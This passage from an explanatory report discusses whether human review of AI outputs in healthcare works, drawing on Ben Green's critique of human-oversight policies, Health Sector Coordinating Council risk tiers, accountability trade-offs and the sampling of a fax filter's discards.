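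*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* estimates that automated workflows could handle about 86% of the alerts in a programme that monitors patients at home. The estimate comes from an analysis of past alerts, not a trial of the automated workflows. A single extreme reading can still need a person's judgment, according to the study, so the remaining 14% may include much of the difficult work.

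Ben Green, a legal and technology scholar, makes the best-known argument against relying on individual review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and often follow bad advice or override good advice.

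Green also argues that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable algorithm can adopt it on the grounds that a person will make the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor, which chose the algorithm and designed the process, can blame that person. The requirement therefore makes the system look safe without making it safer, and it draws attention away from whether the algorithm should be used at all.

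If nobody has measured how well users check an embedded AI feature's outputs, a hospital may rate the feature as low-risk because of a safeguard that hardly works. The Health Sector Coordinating Council puts a feature in its lowest risk category partly because users can easily detect and correct its errors, and in its next category if people review all of its outputs. Both ratings depend on how well users check.

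Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, rather than let it automate decisions unsupervised. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before adoption. Similarly, before a hospital counts staff review as a safeguard for a new AI feature, it could test whether staff catch errors planted in the feature's output.

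The main objection to removing review is that it also removes a route to accountability. When a doctor signs a note, the patient knows who to ask about it, a professional body can investigate, and the doctor has a personal reason to object to a bad system. If software approves the note, the patient may have only a hospital department and a vendor to ask, each of which considers the other responsible. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample policy keeps human review, forbidding clinicians to use AI in a patient's record unless they review the entry for accuracy and sign it.

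The argument that a human signature preserves accountability is convincing where the reviewer has the time and information to find the mistake. It is much weaker where a clinician has a few seconds for each output, because the clinician can then be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing. A hospital could instead preserve accountability by naming the person who decided to automate the check, keeping a record of what the software approved, and giving patients the right to have a person reconsider the result. For some uses this will not be an option, because the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems.

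Even if the hospital settles who is responsible, it would lose users' reports of errors that automatic checks don't cover if it dropped review. Dropping review is therefore easiest to justify for outputs whose mistakes are minor, reversible and easy for software to detect, and hardest to justify for outputs that depend on what somebody saw or heard in the room.

Athenahealth's fax filter already works largely without individual review. Asking staff to look at every discarded fax would undo the filter's benefit. A clinic could instead check a random sample of 300 discarded faxes. If none was a real medical document, the clinic could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 discarded faxes were. It could also add a rule against discarding faxes from known laboratories, which would protect the most important documents without giving anyone another output to read.
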